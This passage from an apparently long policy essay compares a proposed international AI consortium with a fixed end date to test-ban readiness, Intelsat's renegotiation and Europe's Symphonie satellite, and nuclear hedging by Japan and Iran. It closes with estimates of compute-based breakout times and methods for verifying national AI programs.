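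Ogle's editors, who had worked on the readiness program, say it lost support because it was not needed. As a return to atmospheric testing seemed less and less likely, even its supporters in Congress turned to more urgent matters. A known end date for the AI monopoly would probably have the opposite effect, because each year would bring members closer to the day they could use their readiness.

### Deterrent or preparation

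Supporters of open readiness argue that it removes the advantage of resuming tests by surprise. The Soviet Union was the only country testing in the atmosphere for almost eight months in 1961 and 1962, and it would have gained less if American tests had been certain to follow within two months. Readiness deters only if the other side knows about it, and the United States made its preparations public. In September 1964 it announced a rehearsal near Johnston Island in the Pacific, with planes and unloaded weapons, as the New Zealand newspaper Press reported in *Nuclear Tests* (1964).

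Under the timetable, the United States would have exploded its first bomb two months after the Soviet Union resumed testing. If the Soviet Union had repeated its 65-day series, it would have been almost finished by then. Readiness could stop a lead from growing after that, but it could not prevent a well-prepared country from carrying out its planned tests.

Critics can reply that staying ready to test is itself preparation to defect, and a 1963 congressional hearing supports them. The Atomic Energy Commission had been preparing another Pacific test series when the treaty was agreed, and it told Congress that the long-term work for that series was the same as the work for readiness. Soviet observers who saw new piers on Johnston Island could not tell whether the Americans were building them for a planned series or only to stay ready.

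Expectations of this kind had already done some harm in 1961. In February the Joint Chiefs had urged Kennedy to resume testing if there was no agreement within 60 days, and by July the American public favoured testing by more than two to one. American analysts thought Soviet leaders had expected in the spring that the United States would soon resume, and Khrushchev said he had cheered up his scientists with the same prediction. Each government therefore had a reason to keep its test sites ready in case the other resumed testing.

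That July, the physicist Norman Ramsey, who advised the commission, argued for drilling test holes even if the world found out. He thought the drilling would not hamper the talks and would show that the United States was serious. Betts kept the work quiet instead, so the Americans got neither a deterrent nor full readiness.

Neither country has tested in the atmosphere since the 1963 treaty. This is better explained by their freedom to keep testing underground than by American readiness to resume atmospheric tests, because both held back just as consistently after that capability had gone. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, concludes that the treaty made underground tests routine, and these tests gave the designers most of what they needed. A consortium that left its members no lawful way to pursue frontier AI would depend more on deterrence.

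Open readiness probably works best where going first gains little and the others can respond in time. It is less suited to a technology where leaders expect a lead of a few weeks to be decisive, because each would worry that the others' standby teams were about to start. Some states nevertheless maintain latency for decades as a national strategy.

In 1978, Ogle's editors write, the Carter administration decided that any complete test ban should last about as long as the moratorium had, and that small nuclear experiments in Nevada should stay legal throughout. Officials wanted the experiments partly to keep the country ready to resume full testing when the ban expired. Negotiators never concluded the treaty, so nobody learned whether the Soviet government would have accepted the experiments as maintenance or seen them as a sign that the Americans meant to leave the ban.

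## Intelsat: a satellite monopoly with a scheduled renegotiation

MacAskill modelled his AI project on Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization. Its members jointly owned it and used it to run a single world system of communications satellites. They let the United States dominate it at first and promised to negotiate lasting terms a few years later. France and West Germany started on a satellite of their own before those negotiations opened, but Intelsat still did not break up. Competitors took its business slowly, over roughly three decades, and in 2001 its members turned it into a private company.

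### The interim agreement of 1964

The United States had the technology to build a satellite network alone. According to Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), it chose partners because it wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries. It also wanted to forestall the telephone company AT&T, whose planned network would have served mainly rich countries. European governments considered threatening to build a rival network, but realised they couldn't build one and bargained as a bloc instead.

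The agreement of August 1964 committed its members to "a single global commercial communications satellite system". Comsat, a private company that Congress had created in 1962, managed the system and cast the American votes. Each member's votes matched its share of the investment, which the negotiators had estimated from telephone traffic. Hadshar and MacAskill put the American share at 60.1 percent, but the official British text, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966), gives 61.0. The higher figure is almost certainly right, because the negotiators meant the United States to keep a majority after later members joined. Those members could take up to 17 percent of the votes, which would reduce 61.0 percent to 50.6 but 60.1 percent to 49.9.

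For fourteen kinds of important decision, a majority had to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5 percentage points. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 points between them, so the United States also needed some European support. If the members were deadlocked for sixty days over the budgets, contracts or launches of the first satellites, the margin fell to 8.5 points, so on these matters the Europeans could delay a decision but not block it. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously.

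The governing committee had to report its recommendations for lasting arrangements by 1 January 1969. The United States had to call a conference within three months of that report, and members would try to bring the new terms into force by 1 January 1970. The interim terms would stay in force until new ones replaced them, so a missed deadline would prolong the monopoly, whereas the naval limits of 1930 expired on a set date.

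Both sides expected the American lead in technology to shrink. The Europeans therefore accepted poor terms in 1964, expecting to bargain from a stronger position later, and the American negotiators tried to make the interim period as long as possible.

Members could also use inventions made under Intelsat contracts free of charge, but only for the common system, and the rule excluded all rocket technology. A Western European country that wanted its own communications satellite could perhaps learn to build one, but it would need an American rocket to launch it.

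### The definitive agreements of 1973

The conference opened in February 1969. Delegates agreed on a text in May 1971, after Japan and Australia proposed a compromise. It took effect on 12 February 1973, three years late. The new terms needed the approval of two-thirds of the members, holding two-thirds of the investment shares, according to the United Nations treaty record, *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981). The United States still had about half of the shares, so nobody could have reduced its power without its consent.

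| | Interim terms (1964) | Definitive terms (1973) |
|---|---|---|
| American vote | 61 percent, falling to no less than about half | At most 40 percent, however much it used the system |
| Management | Comsat | Intelsat itself, after a transition that ended in 1979 |
| Small members | A committee seat only for a share, or combined shares, of 1.5 percent | One vote per country in a new assembly |
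| Separate satellite systems | No procedure | Allowed if technically compatible and not a cause of significant economic harm to Intelsat |

The preamble kept the aim of a single global system, but the agreement now included a procedure for members to build a separate one. They had to consult Intelsat first. Its findings were only recommendations, and it could not punish a member that ignored them. The United States had originally wanted the findings to be binding.

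### Symphonie begins before the talks

France and West Germany merged their national satellite projects into one, Symphonie, in June 1967, twenty months before the Intelsat conference opened and more than five years before the new terms took effect. Its two satellites over the Atlantic would each carry two television channels or several hundred telephone calls, covering Europe, Africa, the Middle East and part of the Americas.

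The CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970) attributes the project to the two governments' desire to catch up with American industry and, relatedly, to keep Europe from having a minor role in Intelsat. They also hoped that a proven ability to build satellites would win their companies more Intelsat contracts. This partly worked. Firms outside the United States, mostly European, got none of the work on the first generation of Intelsat satellites, 3 percent on the second, 6 percent on the third and at least 28 percent on the fourth.

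None of the interim agreement's fifteen articles forbids a member to build a regional system, although Hadshar and MacAskill write that the interim terms disallowed them. The two governments could therefore claim to be within the rules. They avoided a confrontation by calling Symphonie an experiment, which they hoped would also qualify it for American technical help. Within months they admitted unofficially that it was the first phase of a working system. France then led the demand at the Intelsat talks that the permanent charter allow regional systems.

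By 1970 the project's estimated cost had risen from $40 million to almost $130 million, and the first launch had slipped from late 1969 to mid-1973. The partners had promised each country half of the contracts, and they had to reassign work several times to keep the balance. The project still succeeded as a bargaining move. By December 1970, before either satellite had launched, Intelsat's members had accepted regional systems in principle.

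Canada also moved early. It asked for American help with a domestic satellite in 1968 and launched the satellite in 1972, while the definitive agreements were still awaiting ratification.

### The American conditions for a launch

The United States had prepared for this kind of challenge in September 1965, when President Johnson approved a policy on foreign communications satellites, recorded in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338* (Bundy, 1965). The policy barred American agencies from giving help that would significantly encourage separate systems, and it required any country that wanted American rockets or satellite technology to promise in writing to follow Intelsat's rules.

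American officials did not want Europe to give up on rockets altogether, because they thought a civilian, multinational project would absorb money and engineers that might otherwise go into national missiles. In *Policy Concerning US Cooperation with the European Launcher Development Organization (ELDO)* (Rostow, 1966), the White House offered to assist Europe's joint rocket program, provided the help was consistent with the satellite policy.

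A month after the Symphonie agreement, Johnson approved a softer version of that policy in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338 (Revised)* (Rostow, 1967). Under it, the United States "may decline" to help a project inconsistent with the single system. The rule also covered launches for experiments, and officials did not have to accept a foreign government's account of a satellite's purpose.

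By late 1968 the White House telecommunications office saw launches as its only means of protecting Intelsat. In *INTELSAT Conference; Your Meeting with Leonard Marks on November 6, 1968*, O'Malley (1968) warned that if the United States launched an independent satellite for Canada, it would have no way to refuse the French. He also wrote that France wanted Intelsat to become a coordinating body for three regional systems, with the United States dominant in the Americas, France in Europe and Africa, and the Soviet Union probably in Asia.

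NASA had told the French and Germans in October that it would launch Symphonie for a fee if both sides agreed that the satellite was experimental. A French diplomat complained that the American definition of an experiment seemed to rule out even regular government traffic. The US embassy in Paris reported that France had described so many roles for the satellite that it had probably not chosen one yet. Even an American inspector with full access to the workshops could not have determined whether Symphonie was experimental, because that depended on how it would be used.

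The conditions then became less predictable. In October 1970 the United States promised to launch any satellite that Intelsat had not rejected, even if the United States had voted against it, according to records published by the State Department. Opponents would have needed a two-thirds majority to stop a European satellite. Four months later, under pressure from Comsat and the American space industry, Washington reversed the rule to require two-thirds in favour. *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rogers to President Nixon* reports that the Europeans insisted on launch guarantees if they were to give up their own rocket. They never got a guarantee they could rely on. In June 1972 Washington added that it would not support a European system that also covered former French colonies in North Africa and the eastern Mediterranean.

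### The decision to build Ariane

Symphonie was supposed to fly on Europa II, the joint European rocket. Europa II failed on its test flight in November 1971, and the governments cancelled it in April 1973. Symphonie's owners asked both superpowers for a launch. The Soviet space agency could not offer one before 1976, so the owners had to accept the American conditions.

In July 1973, while negotiations continued, European ministers agreed to build a new rocket, later called Ariane. According to a history published by the European Space Agency (ESA), this was part of a package that also included a crewed laboratory for NASA's space shuttle. The agreement on launching Symphonie came almost a year later, in an exchange of notes that the State Department lists as *Launching of French-German Symphonie communications satellites*. The satellites went up from Florida in December 1974 and August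 1975. Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie* notes that the contract with NASA ruled out commercial use.

André Lebeau, who later headed the French space agency, thought the governments would never have approved Ariane if the United States had simply sold the two launches. Hubert Curien, who also ran the agency, said more cautiously that Symphonie helped bring about the decision, in remarks quoted by Airbus' *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications*. But European governments had begun negotiating over a joint rocket in 1960, before Intelsat existed, and France wanted one throughout. Britain had always doubted that it was worth the money, and West Germany had lost interest after Europa II failed. Both agreed to Ariane only as part of a deal that included projects they cared about more. The American conditions probably tipped a close decision by giving the rocket's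 French supporters an argument the others could not easily answer.

Symphonie and the campaign for regional systems therefore both began well before the members had settled Intelsat's terms. Europe made its larger commitments later. Its governments approved a joint communications satellite program, beginning with a test satellite, in December 1971, when the new terms were known but not yet in force. They chose Ariane five months after the terms took effect. States spent relatively little until they knew what the rules would allow, and then spent much more.

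### How the monopoly wore away

Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. The Soviet Union's rival network, Intersputnik, began in the early 1970s and stayed small. Intelsat's own members did more to weaken its position by setting up their own systems. Canada launched a domestic satellite, and the United States followed in 1974. European telephone administrations founded a regional organisation, Eutelsat, on an interim basis in 1977, and it launched its first satellite in 1983.

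The United States, which had defended the single system longest, then opened the international market as well. American companies applied to compete with Intelsat in 1983, and President Reagan allowed it the next year. The first transatlantic fibre-optic cable followed in 1988. During the 1990s cables took over ordinary telephone calls, and Intelsat turned to other services, especially in places cables didn't reach.

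Competition in rich countries forced Intelsat to cut its prices. Its rules required equal prices for everyone, so poor countries paid less too. Extending the cuts to them was expensive, and with the Cold War over, the United States had less reason to court those countries through satellites. In 1998 Intelsat transferred five satellites to a new Dutch competitor, and in 2001 its members privatised the rest. They kept a small treaty body and required the company to maintain service for countries that depended on it, a duty called the "Lifeline Connectivity Obligation". *Treaty Series 2009* (Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs, 2009) contains the amended text with this obligation.

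Ariane first flew in 1979, and Intelsat became a regular customer. Arianespace (2020), which sells the launches, counted Galaxy 17 as the 38th Intelsat satellite launched on the rocket.

### Why there was no dangerous race

France would have lost money and prestige if it had lost the argument over Intelsat, but it would not have been in danger. Armed forces used satellites, but they sent their most sensitive traffic over separate systems, and the United States encouraged selected allies to share its own. Hadshar and MacAskill concede that AGI would be far more important militarily, for intelligence, cyber operations, drones and strategic planning, and that the United States might be less willing to share it. They suggest limiting full access to a few close allies, which would ease the problem of trust within the project but exclude China.

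Members also gained from staying connected. A telephone network becomes more useful with every country that joins, and Symphonie's backers planned to feed calls from Africa into Intelsat. France joined the definitive agreement in September 1972 and West Germany in July 1973, both while building a possible competitor. An AI model, by contrast, works just as well if no other country uses it. Members would stay in an AI consortium for access to its models, to chips and to trade, but a member that already had enough chips and a copy of the model could do without much of that.

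The Symphonie satellite took seven and a half years from agreement to launch, and the Ariane rocket took about six, so a government that saw a neighbour start such a project could go on negotiating for years without falling behind. Members of an AI consortium would have much less time, since they would already own data centres. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to American rockets, because few companies make them and governments can block their sale. But Europe had to ask for another rocket for every satellite, whereas chips keep working for years, so an export ban would limit what a member could add without affecting what it already had.

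France and West Germany could also work openly. They were helping to write the new charter and expected it to allow regional systems, so a secret program would have gained them nothing. Negotiators can write such permission into a treaty, which makes it the easiest to reproduce of the conditions that kept the peace in Intelsat. MacAskill's draft partly does this by letting the project approve and supervise large training runs conducted elsewhere. The hard part would be designing the test for approval. If Intelsat misjudged the economic harm from a new satellite, it lost some revenue and could lower its prices. A consortium that misjudged the danger of a national AI project might be unable to correct the mistake. Intelsat also left its members free to ignore its findings, which an AI consortium could hardly do.

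Hadshar and MacAskill concede other differences, some of which they think would help. They cite estimates of about $23 billion for the satellite communications market and more than $600 billion for AI, and argue that even a small share of the AI market would be worth joining for. Governments had paid for much of the early satellite technology and had long regulated telephones, while private companies lead in AI and own nearly all the chips. The United States needed no ally's technology in 1964, but it now depends on Taiwan for advanced chips and on the Netherlands for the machines that make them. Its partners could therefore get a better deal, but they might also hold out longer for it.

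The difference between Intelsat and AI that matters most for a sunset is whether the leader's advantage is shrinking or growing. In 1964 the United States traded later influence for early control. Everyone expected its lead to shrink, so it would probably have lost that later influence anyway. Hadshar and MacAskill acknowledge that the United States may be less willing to make that trade if its lead in AI is growing. Each year it would then have more to lose from new terms, and its partners would have less to threaten it with when the talks began.

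## Nuclear latency and hedging: Japan, Iran and a dormant AI program

France and West Germany prepared for new Intelsat terms by building a satellite. A state can also prepare by keeping the means to build something without using them. Japan has had most of what it would need to build nuclear weapons since the 1970s but has never built one. Iran developed a similar ability, and in 2015 it accepted limits on its nuclear program under an agreement that specified when each limit would expire. That agreement is the closest recent parallel to a monopoly with a published end date, although it broke down before most of the limits were due to expire.

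### Latency, hedging and the threshold

A country can acquire latency, the ability to build nuclear weapons, without meaning to, because plants that make fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs. Hedging means keeping that ability on purpose. Ariel Levite's *Never Say Never Again* (2002) describes it as a national strategy between pursuing the bomb and giving up the attempt. A hedging state keeps, or seems to keep, the option of building weapons within a few weeks to a few years. Levite thought this helped explain why the many new nuclear powers that people predicted in the 1960s never appeared.

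Levite and Dalton (2026), in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, use "threshold" only for a state that could build a bomb within three to six months of deciding to. They count about thirty states that explored nuclear weapons between the 1950s and the 1980s. India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea built them, and most experts assume Israel did too. Nearly all the others stopped short or turned back. Hedging has therefore led to restraint far more often than to a bomb. However, none of these states was waiting for a ban to expire, and the United States had promised to defend several of them.

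Vipin Narang's book *Seeking the Bomb* (2022) classifies hedgers by their reasons for hedging, as described in Shaw's 2022 review, *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*. Technical hedgers, such as Argentina and Brazil, face no serious threat but keep the technology. Hard hedgers face a threat without a formal guarantee from a great power, but their politicians disagree about building a bomb. MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear* gives Sweden and Switzerland as examples. Insurance hedgers rely on a powerful ally but shorten the time they would need to build a bomb in case that ally abandons them. Narang sums up their position as "explicitly not now, but explicitly in the future if X happens".

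A consortium member that prepared for the sunset would be an unusual insurance hedger because it would know the date of the event it was insuring against. Japan hedges against the loss of American protection, which may never happen. The consortium member's government could work out when its insurance had to be ready and time its spending to match.

Nuclear hedging is mostly legal. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) forbids most members to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" nuclear weapons but doesn't define "manufacture". Levite and Dalton write that the negotiators understood this. Many governments would renounce the bomb only if they could keep an option for emergencies, including the right to leave the treaty on ninety days' notice with everything they had lawfully built. MacAskill's draft for an AI consortium would create a similar grey area, because it limits large training runs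 but not the means of carrying them out.

### Japan's plutonium

Japan's latency rests mainly on reprocessing, which dissolves used reactor fuel to separate out the plutonium. Japan wants the plutonium for new reactor fuel, but it could also be used in bombs. *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) puts the country's stock of separated plutonium at 44.4 tonnes at the end of 2025. About 9.9 tonnes were in Japan, and the rest was in Britain (21.7 tonnes) and France (12.8 tonnes), where Japanese power companies had sent used fuel for reprocessing.

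The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, assumes that a first bomb takes 8 kilograms of plutonium. By that measure, the stock inside Japan would make more than 1,200 bombs. Nearly all of it is in powder or fuel that also contains uranium, so Japan would have to separate the plutonium again before using it in a weapon.

Japan separated no plutonium in 2025. Its domestic stock still grew by 1.3 tonnes because a French plant had turned Japanese plutonium into reactor fuel and sent it back. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, in *Inventory and Inventory changes of Nuclear Material in Japan*, lists the old reprocessing plant at Tokai as being decommissioned and its much larger successor at Rokkasho as under construction. According to The Nation's *890 Tons of TEPCO N-Fuel kept at Aomori reprocessing plant*, the owner planned to finish Rokkasho in the 2026 fiscal year, and 2,968 tonnes of used fuel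 were stored there.

Several commitments restrict how Japan uses this capacity. Japanese law limits nuclear energy to peaceful purposes, and IAEA inspectors have access to all nuclear material in the country. In June 2026 the agency concluded that all this material had remained in peaceful use. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) also upholds a 2018 policy of reducing the plutonium stock and a rule against holding plutonium without a specific purpose. Both are Japan's own policies, which a later government could change. Levite and Dalton report that Tokyo is now reviewing its three non-nuclear principles of not possessing nuclear weapons, making them or allowing them into the country. They found little public evidence of a plan for a bomb but think Japan could probably build one within months.

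More than three-quarters of Japan's plutonium is in other countries, so Japan could not easily use it in a breakout. Members of a consortium could copy this arrangement by keeping some of their chips in one another's data centres. Each would own computing power that it could not seize in secret, though the host could seize it.

Japan's position has also created envy in South Korea. The United States consented to Japanese enrichment and reprocessing in 1988 but has never given South Korea equivalent permission, and many South Korean politicians now openly call for their country to have nuclear latency too. A consortium that let only some members run large data centres could face the same complaint from the others.

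### Whether latency deters, provokes or helps in bargaining

The statistical evidence is mixed. In 2015 Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach published a dataset of the world's known enrichment and reprocessing plants from 1939 to 2012, covering about thirty countries. They found that latent states, meaning those with such plants, were less likely than other states to become targets in military disputes. But in 2017 Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark found that latency brought few of the benefits people attribute to it and had drawbacks, including a greater risk of sanctions.

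Fuhrmann's book *Influence without Arms* (2024), which combines statistics with case studies, found that nuclear latency strengthened deterrence and gave states more influence, but also set off conflicts and arms races. The effect seems to depend largely on whether rivals believe the state is trying to build a weapon.

None of these studies can fully separate the effect of latency from its causes. Governments seek latency partly because they feel threatened, so latent states may get into more disputes for reasons unrelated to latency. Few states have been latent, and several of the best known were American allies.

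The evidence that latency helps in bargaining comes mostly from individual cases. Sweden explored a bomb in the 1950s, and Levite and Dalton write that it gained American nuclear cooperation and a tacit promise of protection. Italy drew Washington's attention to a weapons project it shared with France and Germany, and eventually got a part in NATO's nuclear arrangements instead. Narang found that Japanese leaders mention the nuclear option whenever their security worsens, and that the United States reaffirms its protection each time. These governments wanted something another state could give them, and so would the members of a consortium negotiating its successor.

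### An agreement with many end dates

Iran's program relied on enrichment. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to raise that share. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent, and bombs usually need about 90 percent.

In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program and closer inspection, and the others lifted many of their sanctions. Most of the time periods set for the limits ran from January 2016, when the main terms took effect.

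| Restriction on Iran | Length | Year of lapse |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium, all of the oldest type | 10 years | 2026 |
| No enrichment above 3.67 percent | 15 years | 2031 |
| No more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium gas | 15 years | 2031 |
| No enrichment at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain | 15 years | 2031 |
| Monitoring of centrifuge production | 20 years | 2036 |
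| Monitoring of uranium mining and milling | 25 years | 2041 |
| Promise never to seek nuclear weapons | Permanent | None |

Limits on more advanced centrifuges would start to loosen after about eight years. The Security Council resolution that endorsed the deal and its special procedure for restoring UN sanctions would both expire in October 2025.

The negotiators staggered the end dates of the limits on Iran's nuclear program and had inspections continue after the limits ended. After 2031, Iran could have enriched as much as it liked while inspectors still counted its new centrifuges. An AI consortium could similarly let members begin national programs some years before it gave up the right to inspect them.

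Iran kept considerable latency under the deal. Its engineers stayed at work, it could continue some research on better centrifuges, and it stored thousands of surplus machines under IAEA monitoring instead of destroying them.

### How to calculate nuclear breakout time

In the debate over Iran's nuclear program, breakout time meant the time needed to produce enough material for one bomb. The IAEA's standard amount for uranium is 25 kilograms. Breakout time depends on the number and quality of the centrifuges and the material they start with.

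Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. Turning an amount *F* of feed into an amount *P* of product and *T* of leftovers takes *P*·V(*p*) + *T*·V(*t*) − *F*·V(*f*) of work, where *f*, *p* and *t* are the uranium-235 shares of the feed, product and leftovers, and V(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)). Iran's oldest centrifuges each did about 0.9 units a year, so 5,060 of them did about 4,550 a year. The table applies this calculation to 25 kilograms of 90 percent enriched uranium and ignores the time needed to rearrange the centrifuges.

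| Starting material | Amount needed | Work units | Time with 5,060 old centrifuges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7%) | 5,500 kg | 4,800 | 13 months |
| 3.67% | 750 kg | 1,300 | 3.5 months |
| 20% | 130 kg | 260 | 3 weeks |
| 60% | 44 kg | 56 | 4 to 5 days |

Enriching uranium means removing uranium-238, and most of the work comes at the beginning, when there is far more of it to remove. A state that holds uranium enriched to 60 percent has done about 99 percent of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

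Before the deal, Iran was running about 10,000 centrifuges and had several tonnes of low-enriched uranium. The formula gives a little under two months to make enough material for one bomb, and American officials said two to three. Under the deal, Iran's 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium gas could have supplied about a quarter of that material, and Iran would have had to make the rest from natural uranium. That would have taken about ten months, close to the official estimate of a year.

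Material alone doesn't make a weapon, though estimates of how soon a state could build one concentrate on material, mainly because outsiders can count it. The Algemeiner's *Iran May Be on the Verge of a Nuclear Weapon* (2025), a commentary that favoured military action, estimated that Iran could build a crude device in about six months. Iran might not have to move its uranium out of inspected sites until the fourth month, which would leave its opponents only weeks to respond. Levite and Dalton write that a covert effort, or "sneak-out", would probably take longer than an open breakout, though how much longer is very hard to estimate.

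### The quarrel over the end dates

Critics said the deal let Iran wait until the limits lapsed and then lawfully build an enrichment industry large enough to produce material for a bomb within weeks. President Obama supported their argument in April 2015, when he told National Public Radio that breakout times would have shrunk almost to zero by the thirteenth to fifteenth year. His officials said he was describing what would happen without a deal, but the calculation supports the critics, because breakout time does approach zero with enough modern centrifuges and no limit on stocks of enriched uranium.

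Supporters answered that without the deal, Iran's breakout time would already be a few months. The ban on weapons was permanent, some of the monitoring would last until 2041, and within fifteen years there might be different leaders or a follow-on agreement. Narang also defends the deal, arguing that it gained time and deepened disagreement within Iran about the bomb.

President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and gave the expiry dates as one of his reasons, though the limit on centrifuge numbers still had more than seven and a half years to run. He also objected to Iran's missiles and its allies in the region, among other things, and had campaigned against the deal from the start, so the dates alone probably did not cause the withdrawal. But they gave opponents an objection that held even if Iran complied fully, because the limits would still expire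 on the same dates.

Iran stayed within the main limits for about a year after the American exit, then broke them one at a time. It passed the stockpile limit in July 2019 and began enriching to 60 percent in April 2021. By late 2024 or early 2025, the Washington Institute, an American think tank, put Iran's breakout time at about a week, and JNS quoted a US Defense Department estimate of less than two weeks.

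The only date that clearly changed behaviour was the deadline for other governments to restore UN sanctions on Iran. Until 18 October 2025, any remaining party to the nuclear deal could file a complaint that would bring the sanctions back after thirty days, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto their return. Britain, France and Germany had tolerated much of Iran's enrichment for years, and they offered to postpone the deadline if Iran resumed talks and inspections. When it did not, they filed a complaint on 28 August, three weeks before the last day that left time for the thirty-day wait. Sanctions returned at the end of September, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. Members of an AI consortium could expect similar behaviour as their monopoly nears its end, if their power to punish expires with it.

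### The attacks and the missing uranium

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined the twelve-day war that followed. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

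Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025. In June 2026 it signed a preliminary agreement with the United States to end the war, a fourteen-point memorandum according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). According to Associated Press' *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026), the head of the IAEA expected his inspectors to return to the enrichment sites, but Tehran replied that this would have to wait for a final deal.

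Inspectors had still not returned by late November. According to a confidential IAEA report described in Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), Iran refused to discuss inspections while under threat of attack. Since the bombing began, the agency has been unable to verify 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. That is enough for ten bombs at 44 kilograms each, which matches the agency's own warning. The agency also doesn't know the exact location of another enrichment plant near Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit on the day the war began. Since then they have seen only the power station at Bushehr.

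Iran says it will keep its NPT obligations as long as it is a member, according to Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026).

Iran's latency did not deter these attacks and was the main stated reason for the first. Levite and Dalton think Iran's leaders could reasonably conclude that stopping short of a bomb had left them exposed, especially compared with North Korea. The attacks destroyed the machines, which inspectors could already count, but left the most dangerous material where nobody could check it. Whether Iran could enrich it further depends on what equipment survived.

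### What a dormant AI program would contain

A consortium member that wanted the same insurance would need chips, electricity, staff and smaller models. The table shows what it could lawfully keep under MacAskill's consortium and under the halt that Scher and colleagues drafted. The conversion times are rough judgements, except for the construction times.

| Asset | MacAskill's consortium | Scher and colleagues' halt | Time to turn it to frontier training |
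|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | No limit on ownership | Large clusters only in monitored facilities | Days, if fast cables already link them |
| Power and buildings | No limit | No direct limit | About 4 to 12 months to build a site |
| Staff | May work on anything below the training limit | May not do research that makes general AI more capable | Immediate if they have stayed in practice |
| Smaller models | Anything trained with up to 10^27 operations | Anything up to 10^24, with approval needed above 10^22 | Immediate, as tools or as a starting point |

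The AI counterpart of nuclear breakout time is the computation needed to train a model divided by the computation a state's chips can do in a day. A country with 100,000 H100 chips would need about 290 days to reach 10^27 operations. If better methods keep cutting the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, the same chips could reach that ability in 96 days a year later and 32 days the year after. The separative work needed for a bomb does not fall like this. Breakout times would therefore shrink every year under an AI agreement that fixed the number of chips, unless it also slowed the spread of methods.

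Smaller models are the closest equivalent to enriched uranium, because part of the training has already been done. A state could continue training a lawful model instead of starting again. This would save much of the computation if the lawful limit was close to the frontier, as it might be just before the monopoly expires, but little if the frontier was far ahead. A model trained with 10^27 operations, for example, has used only a tenth of the computation needed for one trained with 10^28.

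Staff are the hardest asset to judge. Levite and Dalton warn that experts inside a weapons program may know the theory well but have no experience of putting the parts together, and that they often underestimate the difficulties. Iraqi scientists promised Saddam Hussein a technically impossible pace. A government that had kept an AI team on small projects for ten years might be similarly misled about how fast it could train a large model. It might then break out too early, or bargain with a threat it couldn't carry out.

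Construction times matter for states that have to build first. Finke proposed a four-month notice period for leaving an AI agreement because the fastest completed frontier data centre took four months to build. The notice is meant to let the other members stay ahead of an outsider that was just starting to build. It would be shorter than the notice periods in most of the 86 international agreements covered by an earlier study. But it gives little protection against a member whose data centres are already full of chips. To address that, the agreement would have to make those data centres slower to convert, or require the member to give up some chips before it left.

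### What inspectors could see

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from the few companies that make them instead of searching for secret data centres. Inspectors could visit known sites, count the chips and install cameras. They might also be able to confirm where future chips are by timing the chips' responses to signals from servers around the world.

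Finding out what the chips are doing is much harder. Scher and Thiergart doubt that measurements such as power use could reliably distinguish training from serving customers if a government was trying to hide the training. An owner could instead keep a register of every job, and inspectors could rerun a sample in a data centre that both sides trusted, though such a centre would be difficult to build. Several distant sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each might also be linked to train one large model, so inspectors would have to watch fairly small sites too.

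One of the more promising proposals is to restrict the cables between chips. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips that answer customers' questions mostly send out text. Inspectors could allow fast links within groups of, say, 128 chips and only slow links between groups. The data centre could then serve customers efficiently but not train a frontier model. To convert it for training, the owner would have to replace equipment in view of the inspectors' cameras. Similarly, the Iran deal let Iran keep spare centrifuges that it could not use without breaking a seal. The conversion might take only weeks, depending on how many parts the owner had ready.

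To track staff and methods, inspectors would have to rely mainly on information from people. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower protections to work well. The United States has tried a cruder version in Iran, offering up to $20 million for information about the nuclear program. Iran has complained to the IAEA about the offer and stressed the confidentiality of the agency's work, so paying informants can make a state less willing to let inspectors in.

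### Everyday chips and copied methods

Uranium enriched above 20 percent has few peaceful uses, so a large stock of it is a warning in itself. Levite and Dalton suggest judging a nuclear program partly by whether its size fits its stated purpose, and Iran's 60 percent uranium clearly failed that test. No quantity of AI chips would fail it as clearly, because hospitals, banks and film studios all want computing power, and a government could nearly always find customers for more. An inspector might still ask why a data centre had stood idle for a year, or why its owner had paid for fast links that its customers didn't need.

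Hedging would cost less with AI than with nuclear weapons because AI chips can earn money while a program is dormant. Japan has spent heavily on a reprocessing plant that is still unfinished, and Iran endured years of sanctions over its centrifuges. A country with a million AI chips could use them commercially until it decided to develop advanced AI. More states could therefore afford a dormant AI program than ever kept a nuclear one, and fewer would give it up because of the expense.

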